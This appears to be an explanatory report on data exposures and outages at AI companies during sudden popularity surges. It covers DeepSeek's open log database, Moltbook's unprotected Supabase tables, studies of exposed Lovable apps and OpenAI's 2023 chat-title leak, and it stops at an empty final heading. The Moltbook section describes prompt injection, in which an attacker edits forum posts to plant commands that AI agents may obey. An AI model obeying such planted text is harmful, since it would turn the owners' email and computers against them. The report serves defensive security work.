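# Security failures at AI companies during sudden surges in popularity

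## What a surge is and what an AI company has to protect

AI companies have several times exposed users' conversations, passwords or internal files within days or weeks of a product becoming popular. In the best-known case, the Chinese developer DeepSeek left a database open to the internet in January 2025, around the time its chatbot reached the top of Apple's App Store. The subject includes both ordinary web security, which covers databases, passwords and servers, and the newer problem of protecting trained AI models, which are themselves valuable files.

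In this report, a surge is a rise in users or public attention, within days or weeks, that exceeds what a company planned for. Gold, in *Anthropic's Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud*, put ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, at more than 900 million weekly users in early March 2026. A company that has prepared for that many users is not in a surge, but a far smaller service that doubles in a week may well be.

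### Three measured surges

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had a million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune (2023). Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reports a much-repeated estimate from the Swiss bank UBS of 100 million monthly users in January 2023. That figure may be too high. Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, noted that it came from Similarweb, a firm that estimates traffic from data gathered by some browser extensions. He preferred a figure that two people with inside knowledge had given reporters, which was more than 30 million users after two months. Even that was fast growth for a product that had no public users in mid-November, and its success appears to have surprised OpenAI.

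DeepSeek's rise was steeper. Its website averaged about 300,000 visits a day in December 2024 and had 6.2 million on Friday 24 January 2025, according to estimates in Similarweb's *DeepSeek Explodes on the AI Scene, Challenging ChatGPT*. Four days later it had 49 million. By 31 January, daily visits had fallen to 29.2 million, according to TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*. These are again Similarweb's estimates and deserve the same caution, but download counts from another firm, QuestMobile, also rose steeply. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch* gives them as 285,000 in the week from 13 January, 2.26 million the next week and 63 million the week after. The app rose from 31st place to first in the US App Store in about two days, according to Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top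 app in App Store, Google Play*.

Claude, the chatbot of the US developer Anthropic, gained users because of a political dispute. On Friday 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use its model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and many people took its side. Claude ranked 131st among free apps in the US App Store on 30 January, according to PhoneArena's *The top free U.S. App Store app gets to number one*, and reached first place on Saturday 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Part of the climb came before the contract was lost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that the app ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled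 since the start of the year. Free users had increased by more than 60% since January and paid subscribers had more than doubled since October, according to company figures in Carrier Management (2026).

A chart position overstates this kind of growth because charts rank apps by recent popularity, which is a poor measure of how many people use them. Claude's website still had about 3 million weekly visitors that week, against more than 30 million for ChatGPT. Yet on Monday 2 March the service failed for about four hours, and Anthropic spoke of "unprecedented demand". DeepSeek's daily traffic had grown roughly 160-fold in under two months, while Claude's free users had increased by a little over half. Both companies ran into trouble, which suggests that spare capacity matters more than proportional growth. By the same reasoning, an app can reach first place without a surge. Meta's Muse, an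 app that carries out tasks for its user, overtook ChatGPT on the US iPhone chart in September 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*), but Meta has long experience of running services for billions of people.

### What the company holds

An AI company has to protect the data that new users bring as well as its own secrets. In the table below, a credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. An API key is a credential that lets a program use a service on an account holder's behalf. Logs are the records that software keeps of its requests and errors. Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training.

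| Asset | Who wants it | Where it usually sits | What its loss does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Blackmailers, spies, business rivals of the users | Databases behind the website and app, and their backups | Reveals private and professional matters for good |
| Account and payment data | Fraudsters, senders of fake emails | Account database; card numbers often with a payment firm | Allows fraud, and ties chats to named people |
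| Credentials | Anyone who is after the other items | Ideally a dedicated secrets store; in practice also code, settings files and laptops | Opens whatever the credential opens, until the company replaces it |
| Logs | Attackers looking for keys, chats or a map of internal systems | Monitoring and analytics databases, sometimes a supplier's | Can give away several other items at once |
| Source code | Competitors, attackers looking for flaws | Code-hosting services, engineers' machines | Shows how the product works and where it is weak |
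| Unreleased plans | Competitors, investors, journalists | Shared documents, drafts on the company website | Costs the company its timing and some trust |
| Model weights | Governments, competitors, criminals who want a model without safeguards | Training and storage systems, and the servers that answer users | Gives someone else a working copy permanently |

Chats are unusually sensitive because users explain their situation in full to get better answers. A conversation with a chatbot can run to pages, compared with a few words for a search query. Users paste in contracts, medical test results, quarrels with a spouse and an employer's code. Much of this concerns other people who never agreed to share it, and deleting the account name does little good when the text identifies the writer. Chat histories also accumulate. Gold reported that within four days of the Pentagon dispute coming to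 a head, Anthropic introduced a simpler way to import conversations from rival chatbots and gave free users a memory that carries over between conversations. Users presumably wanted both features, but the import tool also means that an account can hold a long record of someone's life on the day it opens.

An AI company also has to protect its logs, which are easy to forget. Engineers trying to find out why an overloaded service keeps failing will often have the software log more detail, which may include what users typed or the keys their programs sent. The company then has a second copy of its most sensitive data in logs that were not designed to hold it.

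A company can disable a stolen password but not stolen model weights. A password works only if some system accepts it, so once the company sets that system to refuse it, every stolen copy is useless. The company still has to notice the theft first, and it cannot undo what the thief did in the meantime. Model weights are a file that works without any such check. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model for as long as they like, without the filters and monitoring that surround the company's own service. The company cannot correct the stolen copy or find out how many more exist. In a comment to a US government agency on models whose developers publish the weights, OpenAI cited its earlier reasoning that access to such a model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". The same is true of a stolen copy. It loses value as better models appear, but that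 does not undo harm done early on.

What most needs protecting depends on the company. DeepSeek had released its models openly, so nobody needed to steal their weights, but its users' chats were still private.

### Systems for the public and systems for models

An AI company runs two broad sets of systems. One serves the public and includes the website and apps, the login pages, the databases of accounts and chats, and the API through which other companies' programs send requests. These systems have to accept traffic from strangers, and engineers change them all the time. Researchers use the other set to train models and store the results, and only a limited number of staff should be able to reach it.

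OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes separate research environments meant to protect weights and "algorithmic secrets" (the company's unpublished methods) while leaving researchers enough access to do their work. It calls unreleased weights "paramount to protect". Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists measures including permissions that expire after a set time, divided networks, special storage for credentials, and a rule that several people must approve a change to the infrastructure. This is the company's own description of its design, which is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

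The division cannot be complete, because the weights must also be present wherever the model answers users. A server that produces answers loads the weights into working memory, or a share of them if the model is spread over several chips. Weights "must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used", according to OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. A company therefore cannot lock away the weights of a model it sells, as it can most valuable files. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reports that OpenAI has said attackers are already targeting AI models.

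A user's question passes through the public systems to one of these servers, which sends back text without giving the user access to the weights file. Someone who breaks into the chat database therefore has the chats but not yet the weights. An obvious way to get the weights is to use a credential that an engineer has left in the database and that the system holding the weights will accept. This is why a small leak of keys can matter more than a large leak of email addresses.

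Growth gives an AI company more places to guard. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technology, and that the agreement would expand its capacity to answer users in Asia and Europe. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their clouds. They may not all hold the model's weights, since a seller can pass requests on to servers elsewhere, but any new site that runs the model needs a copy. OpenAI promises reviews before deployment under its programme for partner countries, because it says some advanced models may carry risks that rule out certain locations. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, drew up five security levels meant to grade such defences by how strong an attacker they could stop.

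### Exposure, breach, outage and attack

News reports often confuse exposures, breaches, outages and attacks. An exposure leaves data or a system open to people who should not have access, whether or not any of them has used it. In a breach, someone is known to have obtained data or entered a system without permission. In an outage, users cannot use the service. An attack is a deliberate attempt, successful or not, to overload, damage or enter a system.

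A company needs access records to tell an exposure from a breach. If it kept no log of who opened a database, it can truthfully report no evidence of a breach, but that gives little reason to believe none occurred. An exposure can also happen without an attacker. On 27 January 2025, DeepSeek announced "large-scale malicious attacks", but did not specify what they were, and limited new registrations, according to TechTarget. For people trying to sign up, the attack was also an outage. DeepSeek's open database, which made headlines the same week, was an exposure, and an attack on the service would not by itself explain it.

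Claude's failure on 2 March 2026 was an outage. Complaints on Downdetector, a site that collects reports of faults, peaked at nearly 2,000 around 11:40 UTC. Anthropic posted its first notice nine minutes later and declared the outage resolved at 15:47. In its incident log, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), Anthropic first traced the trouble to its website and to logging in and out, and said the API was "working as intended". At 13:37 it added that some API functions were failing too. Carrier Management, whose account covers events up to 14:05, nevertheless reported that businesses with Claude built into their own systems were unaffected. Anthropic gave no cause in the log. It mentioned unprecedented demand in a separate statement, alongside the repair work, but did not explain how the two were connected. High demand is still a likely explanation, because in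 April Anthropic acknowledged that consumer growth had hurt reliability, especially at peak hours.

Nine days later Claude failed again for almost three hours, this time because routine maintenance had slowed the main application database. Website requests failed and some users could not sign in, while the API kept working, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). Neither notice mentions an intruder or lost data. An outage during a surge is therefore poor evidence of an attack, and the surge itself may not have caused it.

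### How a surge could weaken security

Surges could cause security failures in several ways, though it is hard to establish whether they do. Criminals and foreign intelligence services learn from a company's fame that it now has something worth stealing. Fame also attracts security researchers, who look for flaws in order to report them. Their attention can make a company appear to be getting less secure when outsiders are only finding more of the flaws it already had.

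During a surge, engineers have to add servers and alter databases while the service is under load, with less time to test each change. If the company runs short of computing power, it may turn to new suppliers, whose staff and systems then handle some of its data or its models. Hiring security staff also takes time. Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) described DeepSeek as a small startup founded in 2023. Its downloads rose from 2.26 million one week to 63 million the next, which was too little time to recruit and train a security team, so existing staff had to cope.

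## Closing databases to the public: DeepSeek and Moltbook

Overstretched staff need to know what outsiders can already access before they can defend anything. Researchers from Wiz, a firm that sells cloud security, found a database that anyone could read at DeepSeek and, a year later, another at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each took only minutes to find. In both cases, outsiders apparently knew about the exposure before the company did.

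### The order of work

A company should begin by listing every address where its systems can be reached from the internet. Even a small company can have dozens besides its main website. Most are subdomains, which add a word before the company's domain name, for example for a status page or a test copy of the app. Engineers create them and then forget them, so internal records are unreliable. The company should also search for addresses as an outsider would, by checking the public registers of website security certificates and trying likely names. Its cloud provider's inventory will add servers that have only a numeric address. The company should first examine any address that the outside search found but that is missing from its internal records.

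The next step is to scan all of the server's ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept connections. There are more than 65,000 of them, and each program that accepts connections listens on at least one. Websites use ports 80 and 443, while databases, monitoring tools and remote-login programs have their own customary numbers. A browser tries the web ports unless its user specifies another, so a server can look harmless in a browser while a database accepts connections on a different port.

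A tester then has to connect to every open port without a credential and see whether the service returns anything. The tester should work from outside the company's network, because firewalls often let staff through and a test from the office can miss what a stranger would see. If the app gives each visitor's browser a key, as many do, the tester should also try that key, and then an ordinary account that should see only its own data. It is also worth trying to change a record, because a fix that blocks reading can leave writing open, as happened at Moltbook.

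These checks are harder to keep up during a surge, since engineers may add servers every day and the list of them soon goes out of date. The scans can run automatically each night, but a named person has to read the results. Because the checks will sometimes miss something, a company can limit the damage in advance by keeping chats and credentials out of its logs. After an exposure, it has to replace every credential that outsiders could have accessed.

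### What Wiz found at DeepSeek

In late January 2025, while DeepSeek was in the headlines, researchers at Wiz examined the company's internet-facing systems and found around 30 subdomains. Most were unremarkable, such as the chatbot, a status page and documentation for programmers, and nothing on the web ports suggested a serious risk. The researchers then tried other ports and found that two of the subdomains also responded on 8123 and 9000.

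Those are the usual ports for ClickHouse, an open-source database that can search very large tables quickly and that many companies use for logs. The names of the two addresses suggested a development server and a step in the login process, so someone reading a list of subdomains would have had little reason to expect either one to lead to stored chats.

ClickHouse includes a web page where users can type queries and read the results. The researchers opened that page without a password and requested a list of tables. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January 2025. Each entry included a time, the DeepSeek service that had produced it and the logged text, in which Wiz found unencrypted user chats and API keys. The entries also revealed the names of internal parts of DeepSeek's API and the structure of its folders, which would have shown an intruder how some of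 the systems behind the chatbot were organized.

Wiz did not specify whose keys they were. If they belonged to DeepSeek's customers, a thief could have used the service at the customers' expense. Keys that DeepSeek's own programs used to access one another would have been worse, because they might have opened systems that did require a login. An engineer who finds keys in a log has to assume they are internal until someone has traced each one.

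Fortune (2025) repeated Wiz's finding that visitors to the open page could control all of the database's operations as well as read its logs. An intruder could have copied the table, deleted it or added false entries. ClickHouse can also read files from its server's disk if its settings allow this, and Wiz warned that an attacker might have used that function to take passwords and company documents. Wiz also warned of privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses limited access to one system to gain wider rights over others.

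Wiz tested none of these further steps. Its researchers looked at the tables closely enough to describe them but ran no intrusive queries, as is normal for researchers looking for flaws in other people's systems. They confirmed that the table contained chats and keys, but whether an attacker could also have stolen files or reached other systems depended on settings they never examined. News reports that describe DeepSeek's internal systems as wide open go further than the evidence.

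DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz published its account on Wednesday 29 January.

### When the exposure began and who else found it

DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025. The oldest log entry was from two weeks before the release and about three weeks before the app reached first place. Wiz did not specify whether the early entries included chats. If they did, DeepSeek was already logging chats before its surge in popularity, so the surge was not the reason it did so.

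The log entries go back to 6 January, but the table may have become public before or after that date, because each entry carries the date of the event it records. DeepSeek may have left the database open from the day it was set up, or kept it closed until an engineer moved it to another server or loosened a firewall during the worst days of late January. The exposure could even be older than the entries, since many companies set their log databases to delete old entries automatically. Wiz would have found the same table in all three cases.

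DeepSeek's database exposure is the best-known at an AI company during a surge in popularity, but the evidence is equally consistent with the surge having caused it or not. The only firm date is Wiz's discovery in the last days of January. DeepSeek could settle the question if it kept a record of its firewall and server changes. Companies that regularly scan the whole internet for open ports might also have older evidence.

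The number of people affected is also uncertain. The table held "over 1 million" entries, but Similarweb estimated 49 million visits to DeepSeek's website on 28 January alone, and one visit can produce several entries. Unless the true number of entries was far larger than 1 million, the table cannot have been a complete record of the service. It may have covered some of the servers or a sample of the requests.

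Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether anyone else got in. Wiz found the database within minutes using ordinary methods that criminals and intelligence services also use, so others may have found it first. DeepSeek might be able to tell from its connection records. Records inside the database would be weaker evidence, because anyone with full control of a database can usually delete the traces of a visit.

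### Keeping chats and credentials out of logs

An open log database would have been much less embarrassing if it had held only times and error codes. Engineers mostly use logs to learn which request failed, in which part of the system, and how long it had been running. They can usually work this out from a random request number, a time, the name of the service, an error code and the length of the user's message. The wording of the message rarely helps, because a server that runs out of memory on a long document does so whatever the document is about.

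Chats still get into logs. An engineer may turn on more detailed logging to diagnose a fault and forget to turn it off. Software that crashes may log everything it was handling. API keys are sent in a request's header, the part that carries technical details, so a log that keeps full headers records the key of every customer whose program calls the service. During a surge, software crashes more often and staff are too tired to clean up afterwards.

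The safest design is to log only a short list of permitted fields and drop everything else, including any field a programmer adds later without thinking about logs. Some companies instead search their logs for sensitive data to remove. That works fairly well for API keys, because many kinds begin with a recognisable string and have a fixed length. It works badly for chats, because no search pattern reliably finds the sentence in which a person describes a diagnosis or names an employer.

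Some faults depend on what the user typed, and during the first bad outage engineers would abandon a rule against ever reading it. The company can keep a small sample of failed conversations in a separate store that few people can open and that deletes its contents after some days. Ordinary logs should also expire early. If the company keeps them for a week, an intruder who finds them gets only that week's data, provided that somebody closes the database before the intruder returns for more.

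Testing whether all this works takes only minutes. A tester types an invented phrase into the chatbot, sends a request with a dummy key, and then searches every log system for both, including those that suppliers run. If either turns up, some program is still copying what users send. The test is worth repeating after each change to the logging, especially one made at night during an outage.

### Moltbook and row level security

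DeepSeek's logs did not need to be on the public internet. But many newer apps, including Moltbook, work only if visitors' browsers can reach the database, so closing a port is not a solution.

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents, programs that use a language model to act for their owners, post and comment on one another's posts. It attracted wide public attention within days, 404 Media reported, largely because some people took it for an uncontrolled experiment in machines talking among themselves. An AI had written all of the site's software, a practice programmers call vibe coding. The founder said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" but had supplied a vision for the architecture.

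On a traditional website, the browser sends a request to the company's server, where a program works out what the user may see and fetches only that from the database. Supabase, the hosting service that Moltbook used, provides a database with a ready-made API, so the browser can query the database directly. Small teams like it because they have much less software to write. The browser needs a key to identify the project, and that key is public from the start because anyone can read the code that a web page sends to a browser.

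The protection has to come from the database itself, through row level security. This is a set of rules, attached to each table, on which rows a given user may read or change. Take a table of private messages in which every row holds one message with its sender and recipient. A suitable rule would return a row only if the person asking is the sender or the recipient. Someone who queries the table with the public key and no account then gets an empty list, and someone who has signed in gets their own messages. Without any rule the same query returns everybody's messages. The public key is harmless in the first case, as it only tells Supabase which project the request is for, and in the second it opens the whole table. (Supabase also issues a secret key that bypasses the rules, which belongs on the company's own servers and never in a web page.)

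Moltbook had no such rules. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors, found the public key in the page's code within minutes, and used it to send the database a test query. The query should have returned nothing, but it returned the tokens of the site's most popular agents. The researchers then requested tables that did not exist, and the error messages included the names of tables that did. Using these messages and a standard query for a description of the database, they mapped the entire database and counted about 4.75 million accessible records.

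The records included 1.5 million API tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, and 4,060 unencrypted private conversations between agents. Some of these conversations contained keys for outside services such as OpenAI's, so Moltbook's fault also exposed accounts at other companies.

Wiz put the number of exposed email addresses at 35,000. One table held personal information on about 17,000 owners of agents, and another held 29,631 email addresses from people who had signed up for early access to an upcoming product. These add up to more than 46,000, so either many of the owners' records had no email address or the two tables overlapped. The owners' table also showed that each owner had an average of 88 of the 1.5 million agents that had made the site famous.

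The login test from the list above would have caught this fault if anyone had run it with the public key. A port scan would not have, because the database was supposed to be reachable from the internet.

### Why the first repair was not enough

Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of Saturday 31 January and worked with him on a repair that took a little over three hours. The steps below come from Wiz's published timeline.

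| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts the maintainer by direct message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that strangers can read the table of agents, with tokens and email addresses |
| 23:29 | First fix closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Second fix closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that it can still alter any post |
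| 00:44 | Third fix blocks changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, covering early-access sign-ups, identity checks and developers' apps |
| 01:00 | Final fix closes the remaining tables |

Three hours is fast for a weekend night, but the first fix covered only the tables in the first report and left others open. Row level security works table by table, so a rule on the agents' table doesn't protect the messages table. It also uses separate rules for reading and changing data. Visitors had to be able to read public posts, but nobody had yet written the rule to stop them from editing those posts. For 75 minutes after the first fix, anyone with the public key could still rewrite any post on the site.

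A list of all the tables would have shortened the night's repairs, and so would a different order of work. The maintainer could have closed the database to the public first, repaired it with nobody connected, and reopened it one table at a time. In PostgreSQL, the database software underneath Supabase, turning on row level security for a table without writing any rules blocks ordinary users from that table. Doing this to every table would have broken the site for an hour or two. An outage at the height of the site's fame would have been painful, which may be why people in this position tend to patch a running service, but keeping the site up left its users' tokens exposed during the repairs.

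Write access was more dangerous than read access because it let an attacker change what every reader of Moltbook saw, and most of those readers were agents. A language model does not reliably distinguish the text it is reading from the instructions it should follow, so an attacker can put commands in a post that agents may obey, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that can also open its owner's email or run programs on the owner's computer might then misuse that access outside Moltbook. By editing the most popular posts, an attacker could have shown such commands to thousands of agents at once, under names the agents' owners had come to trust.

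Changes are also hard to undo. A leak leaves the company's own data intact, but after a period of open editing the company cannot tell which records are genuine unless it has a clean backup or a history of changes. Wiz thought the exposure raised questions about the integrity of everything on the site, including the votes. Its own test was a harmless edit to an existing post. After the third fix, the researcher could no longer change the post back, and the Moltbook team had to delete it some hours later.

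On Moltbook, read access could also let an attacker write, because anyone who stole an agent's token could post as that agent through the site's normal functions, even after the maintainer had closed every table.

Moltbook's exposure lasted at most about four days from launch, a much tighter limit than anyone can set for DeepSeek. In that time, both Wiz and another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the fault, and 404 Media reported it. Since two parties who publish their findings found it so quickly, someone who does not publish theirs quite likely found it too.

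### Replacing what was exposed

Closing a database doesn't remove the copies people have already made, so the company also has to replace every credential that outsiders could have reached, even if it has no particular reason to think anyone took it. DeepSeek had to replace any key that appeared in the log table. Replacing the passwords in files on the same server would also have been prudent, because Wiz had not ruled out that the database could read them. Moltbook had to replace all 1.5 million tokens.

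Engineers should first replace the credentials that give the most access. For each one, they should issue a new credential, switch the company's programs to it and then disable the old one. Before discarding the old credential, they should check where and when it was last used, since a successful login from an unfamiliar place may be the only evidence of a breach they get. Replacing a credential can interrupt the service if a forgotten program still depends on the old one. During a surge, that risk makes it very tempting to wait for a quieter week, but a thief can use the old credential until it is disabled.

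A company cannot replace every credential that its database exposes. Moltbook could cancel its own tokens, but only the owners of the OpenAI accounts could cancel the OpenAI keys that agents had sent each other in private messages. The company's only remedy for such keys is to notify their owners quickly, which requires knowing whose messages contained them.

### How common the fault is

Moltbook's founder made a common mistake. Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, worked with the German newspaper Handelsblatt on a large study of similar apps, released in November 2026. The apps were made with Lovable, a Swedish service that builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects dating from December 2025 to September 2026, and they examined those that stored their data in Supabase. The counts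 in the table come from KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), except for the last, which comes from Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026).

| Group of apps | Number | Share of the Supabase apps |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable projects in the archive | 159,041 | |
| Kept their data in Supabase | 34,545 | 100% |
| Sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in | 24,664 | 71% |
| Had email addresses among those records | 7,403 | 21% |
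| Flagged by a classifier as exposing sensitive data | about 4,000 | about 12% |

The 71% is not a failure rate, because some apps, such as shops with online catalogues, have to show database records to people who have not logged in. Email addresses are a better sign of trouble, though the researchers noted that some were public contact addresses or test data. The last row comes closest to a count of real exposures, but it relies on an automatic classifier that flagged an app once its confidence reached 85%. Ganglani gives this group as 15.9% of all Lovable apps that use Supabase, but that figure matches its share of the 24,664 apps that sent records. Its share of all the Supabase apps is closer to 12%.

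In one serious case, a forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and over 200,000 chat messages, according to KIberblick. The researchers also found over 1,000 records with passport numbers and 280,000 emails that one business had sent to its customers.

The study's estimate could be too high or too low. Common Crawl does not hold a representative sample of Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security reviews, so it gains from alarming results. But the researchers may have missed some exposures, because they made only limited read requests, did not download whole databases, and left out apps that use Lovable's own built-in database. Probably about one in ten of the apps they examined exposed something private, with a wide margin of error either way.

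Other scans also found many open databases, though the rates vary with the method. UpGuard, a security firm, checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and found 16,326 databases (about 5%) with tables that anyone could read, of which 9,104 held personal data. These figures, from September 2026, appear in *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a sales page of Abbi Labs, which scans such apps. UpGuard requested only the table named "users" from each database, so it would have missed apps that kept their private data under another name. According to KIberblick, Christopher Helm examined 670 German websites in May 2026 and found nearly half of the Supabase databases open.

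Publicly accessible apps can also expose data without a database query. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable and similar tools, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had listed many of these apps.

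The fault persists largely because an app without row level security works normally for its owner, who signs in, sees the right data and has no reason to wonder what a stranger would see. Ganglani notes that the protection stays off for a table until someone turns it on. Turning it on without suitable rules makes the app stop working, and a hurried builder may then accept a rule so broad that it lets everyone in again. A check for missing rules will not catch this. In *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security an AI app builder* (2026), Naryzhnykh, who takes over apps built with such tools, describes how to examine the rules themselves. KIberblick advises testing the finished app with an account that should have no rights.

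Lovable has known about the problem since at least May 2025, when *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had failed to fix the flaw months after being told of it. The claim came from a competitor's employee, so it calls for some caution. The same week, a public register of software flaws listed the fault, which let strangers read or change tables in the apps Lovable generated, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data (Intruder, *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025). When Handelsblatt asked Lovable about the newer findings in 2026, the company called the problem industry-wide.

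Lovable's position has some merit, because only the person who commissioned an app knows for certain whether a table of names is a public directory or a list of patients. But Lovable sells to people who cannot program, and it is unreasonable to expect them to write access rules for a database they may not know they have. If the tool kept every table closed until the customer opened it, the customer would still decide what to make public, and the usual mistake would break a page instead of leaking data.

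Since 30 October 2026, Supabase no longer makes new tables reachable through its public API by default, according to Abbi Labs. Existing tables keep the access they had, so an older app that suddenly becomes popular will be as open as it was at launch unless someone has restricted access.

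## Changing servers under load without mixing up users' data

A company can show one customer's data to another even if its databases are closed to outsiders. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw titles from other people's chat histories. The cause was a fault in the software that connected ChatGPT's servers to a store of temporary data, not an attack. It is hard to run a service with many users without this kind of software.

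### Why growing services share connections

Whenever someone opens a chatbot, its servers must look up who the user is, what they have paid for and their past chats. Querying the main database every time would soon overload it at a popular service, so the servers use a cache, which keeps copies of frequently used data in fast memory. In *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users*, Zhang (2026) describes how OpenAI's cache handles most requests to read data, leaving the rest to the database.

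The servers also share database connections. Opening a connection takes time, and a database accepts only a limited number. The limit is 5,000 for each database server OpenAI uses. A connection pool keeps a set of connections open and assigns one to each request. When the request finishes, the connection returns to the pool and is reused for another user's request. In OpenAI's tests, pooling cut the average time to connect from 50 milliseconds to 5.

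During a surge, a company has little choice but to use both techniques. When ChatGPT's image generator went viral, more than 100 million people signed up within a week and the amount of new data written to the database rose more than tenfold, according to Zhang. Mistakes with connections also matter more on a busy service. In February 2023, OpenAI's engineers were recovering from another failure when new copies of the database bypassed the pool and exceeded the connection limit. This caused another 21-minute outage, according to the company's *Postmortem*.

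A single pooled connection may carry data for thousands of users a day, one after another. This is safe as long as the server reads the response to each request before sending the next.

### How one user's answer reached another

OpenAI's cache ran on Redis, an open-source program that holds data in memory, and ChatGPT's servers connected to it through a free library called redis-py. Redis answers requests in the order they arrive and doesn't label each answer with its request, so the library gave each request the next answer in the queue.

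Suppose two subscribers, Ines and Tom, check their payment details within a few seconds of each other. The names are invented, but the sequence follows OpenAI's account of the fault.

1. Ines opens her subscription page. A server takes a connection from the pool and asks Redis for her details.
2. The server cancels the request after sending it but before reading the answer, perhaps because Ines has closed the page.
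3. Redis knows nothing of the cancellation and sends her details anyway. They wait, unread, on the connection.
4. The library returns the connection to the pool as if the request had finished normally.
5. Tom opens his subscription page. The server happens to take the same connection and asks for Tom's details.
6. The server reads the first answer waiting, which is Ines's. It has the expected format, so Tom sees her name, address and part of her card number.
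7. Tom's own details arrive and wait for the next person whose request uses that connection.

OpenAI found that most mismatches only caused an error message. If the next request had been for a list of chats, for example, the server would have received payment details instead and shown an error. Data reached the wrong person only when the leftover answer was of the type the next request called for.

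At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled requests. The company did not say what the change was. The library already had the weakness, but the change created many more chances for step 2 to happen.

Some programmers already knew about the weakness. *Off by 1* (drago-balto, 2023) reported it on GitHub, where the library's maintainers keep its code, on 17 March, three days before ChatGPT failed. In its short demonstration, a program cancelled a request for an item called "foo", asked for "bar" and received "foo". Each later answer was also one place behind. An earlier GitHub discussion, *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, noted that changes to the library had already brought the fault back twice. One participant had encountered the fault at the transport company Lyft, where a server took perhaps a day to develop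 a single bad connection. Staff there often restarted the server, which is a natural response to an occasional error but does not fix the cause.

### What other users could see

Some users saw the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described them as "a small percentage of users" in a statement quoted by selfboot.cn (2023). Because a title summarises the conversation, it can easily reveal an illness or a divorce. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active at about the same time.

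OpenAI said the fault may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. The details were names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI's account did not include the total number of active subscribers, so the percentage can't be converted into a number of people.

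The 1.2% is also a count of people whose details others might have seen. OpenAI believed that the number whose details were actually seen was "extremely low", because another subscriber had to open either the "Manage my subscription" page between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time or a subscription confirmation email that OpenAI had generated in those hours and sent to the wrong person.

The first condition is a good reason to expect few cases, since few people check their subscription on a given morning. The second is a weaker reason, because people tend to open emails about payments, and a misdirected email stays in the inbox after the company has repaired its servers. However, those emails contained only the card type and last four digits. OpenAI also acknowledged that both kinds of mix-up might have occurred before 20 March, although it had not confirmed any earlier cases.

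The exposure of the chat titles was a breach because other users saw them, even though those users had done nothing wrong. Regulators in Italy and South Korea later acted over the failure.

### How rare faults behave at scale

A fault like this can go unnoticed for years in a small service if, for example, only one request in a million gets another user's answer.

| Requests a day | Wrong answers expected per day | Average time between them |
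|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 days |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 day |
| 100 million | 100 | about 14 minutes |

At 10,000 requests a day, a two-week test would have about a 13% chance of producing any wrong answers. Suppose also that 99 in every 100 wrong answers end in an error message. Running the same software, the small service would then show one user another's data about once in 27 years, and the large one about once a day.

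The calculation probably understates the problem because it assumes a constant fault rate. An overloaded server responds slowly, so programs waiting for it give up, and the number of cancelled requests rises with traffic.

OpenAI attributed the March failure to the library's bug and its own 1 a.m. change, not to growth. But one of its repairs was to enlarge the Redis cluster, the group of machines that shared the cache's work, to make connection errors less likely "at extreme load". The company also wrote that it could not have scaled ChatGPT without Redis. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT down*, the failure came less than a week after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 model and after several other incidents in the preceding days. Growth therefore explains why so many people's data passed through shared connections, and probably why a rare fault appeared so quickly. Whether heavy traffic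 led to the 1 a.m. change is unknown.

### A similar mix-up at Google in 2025

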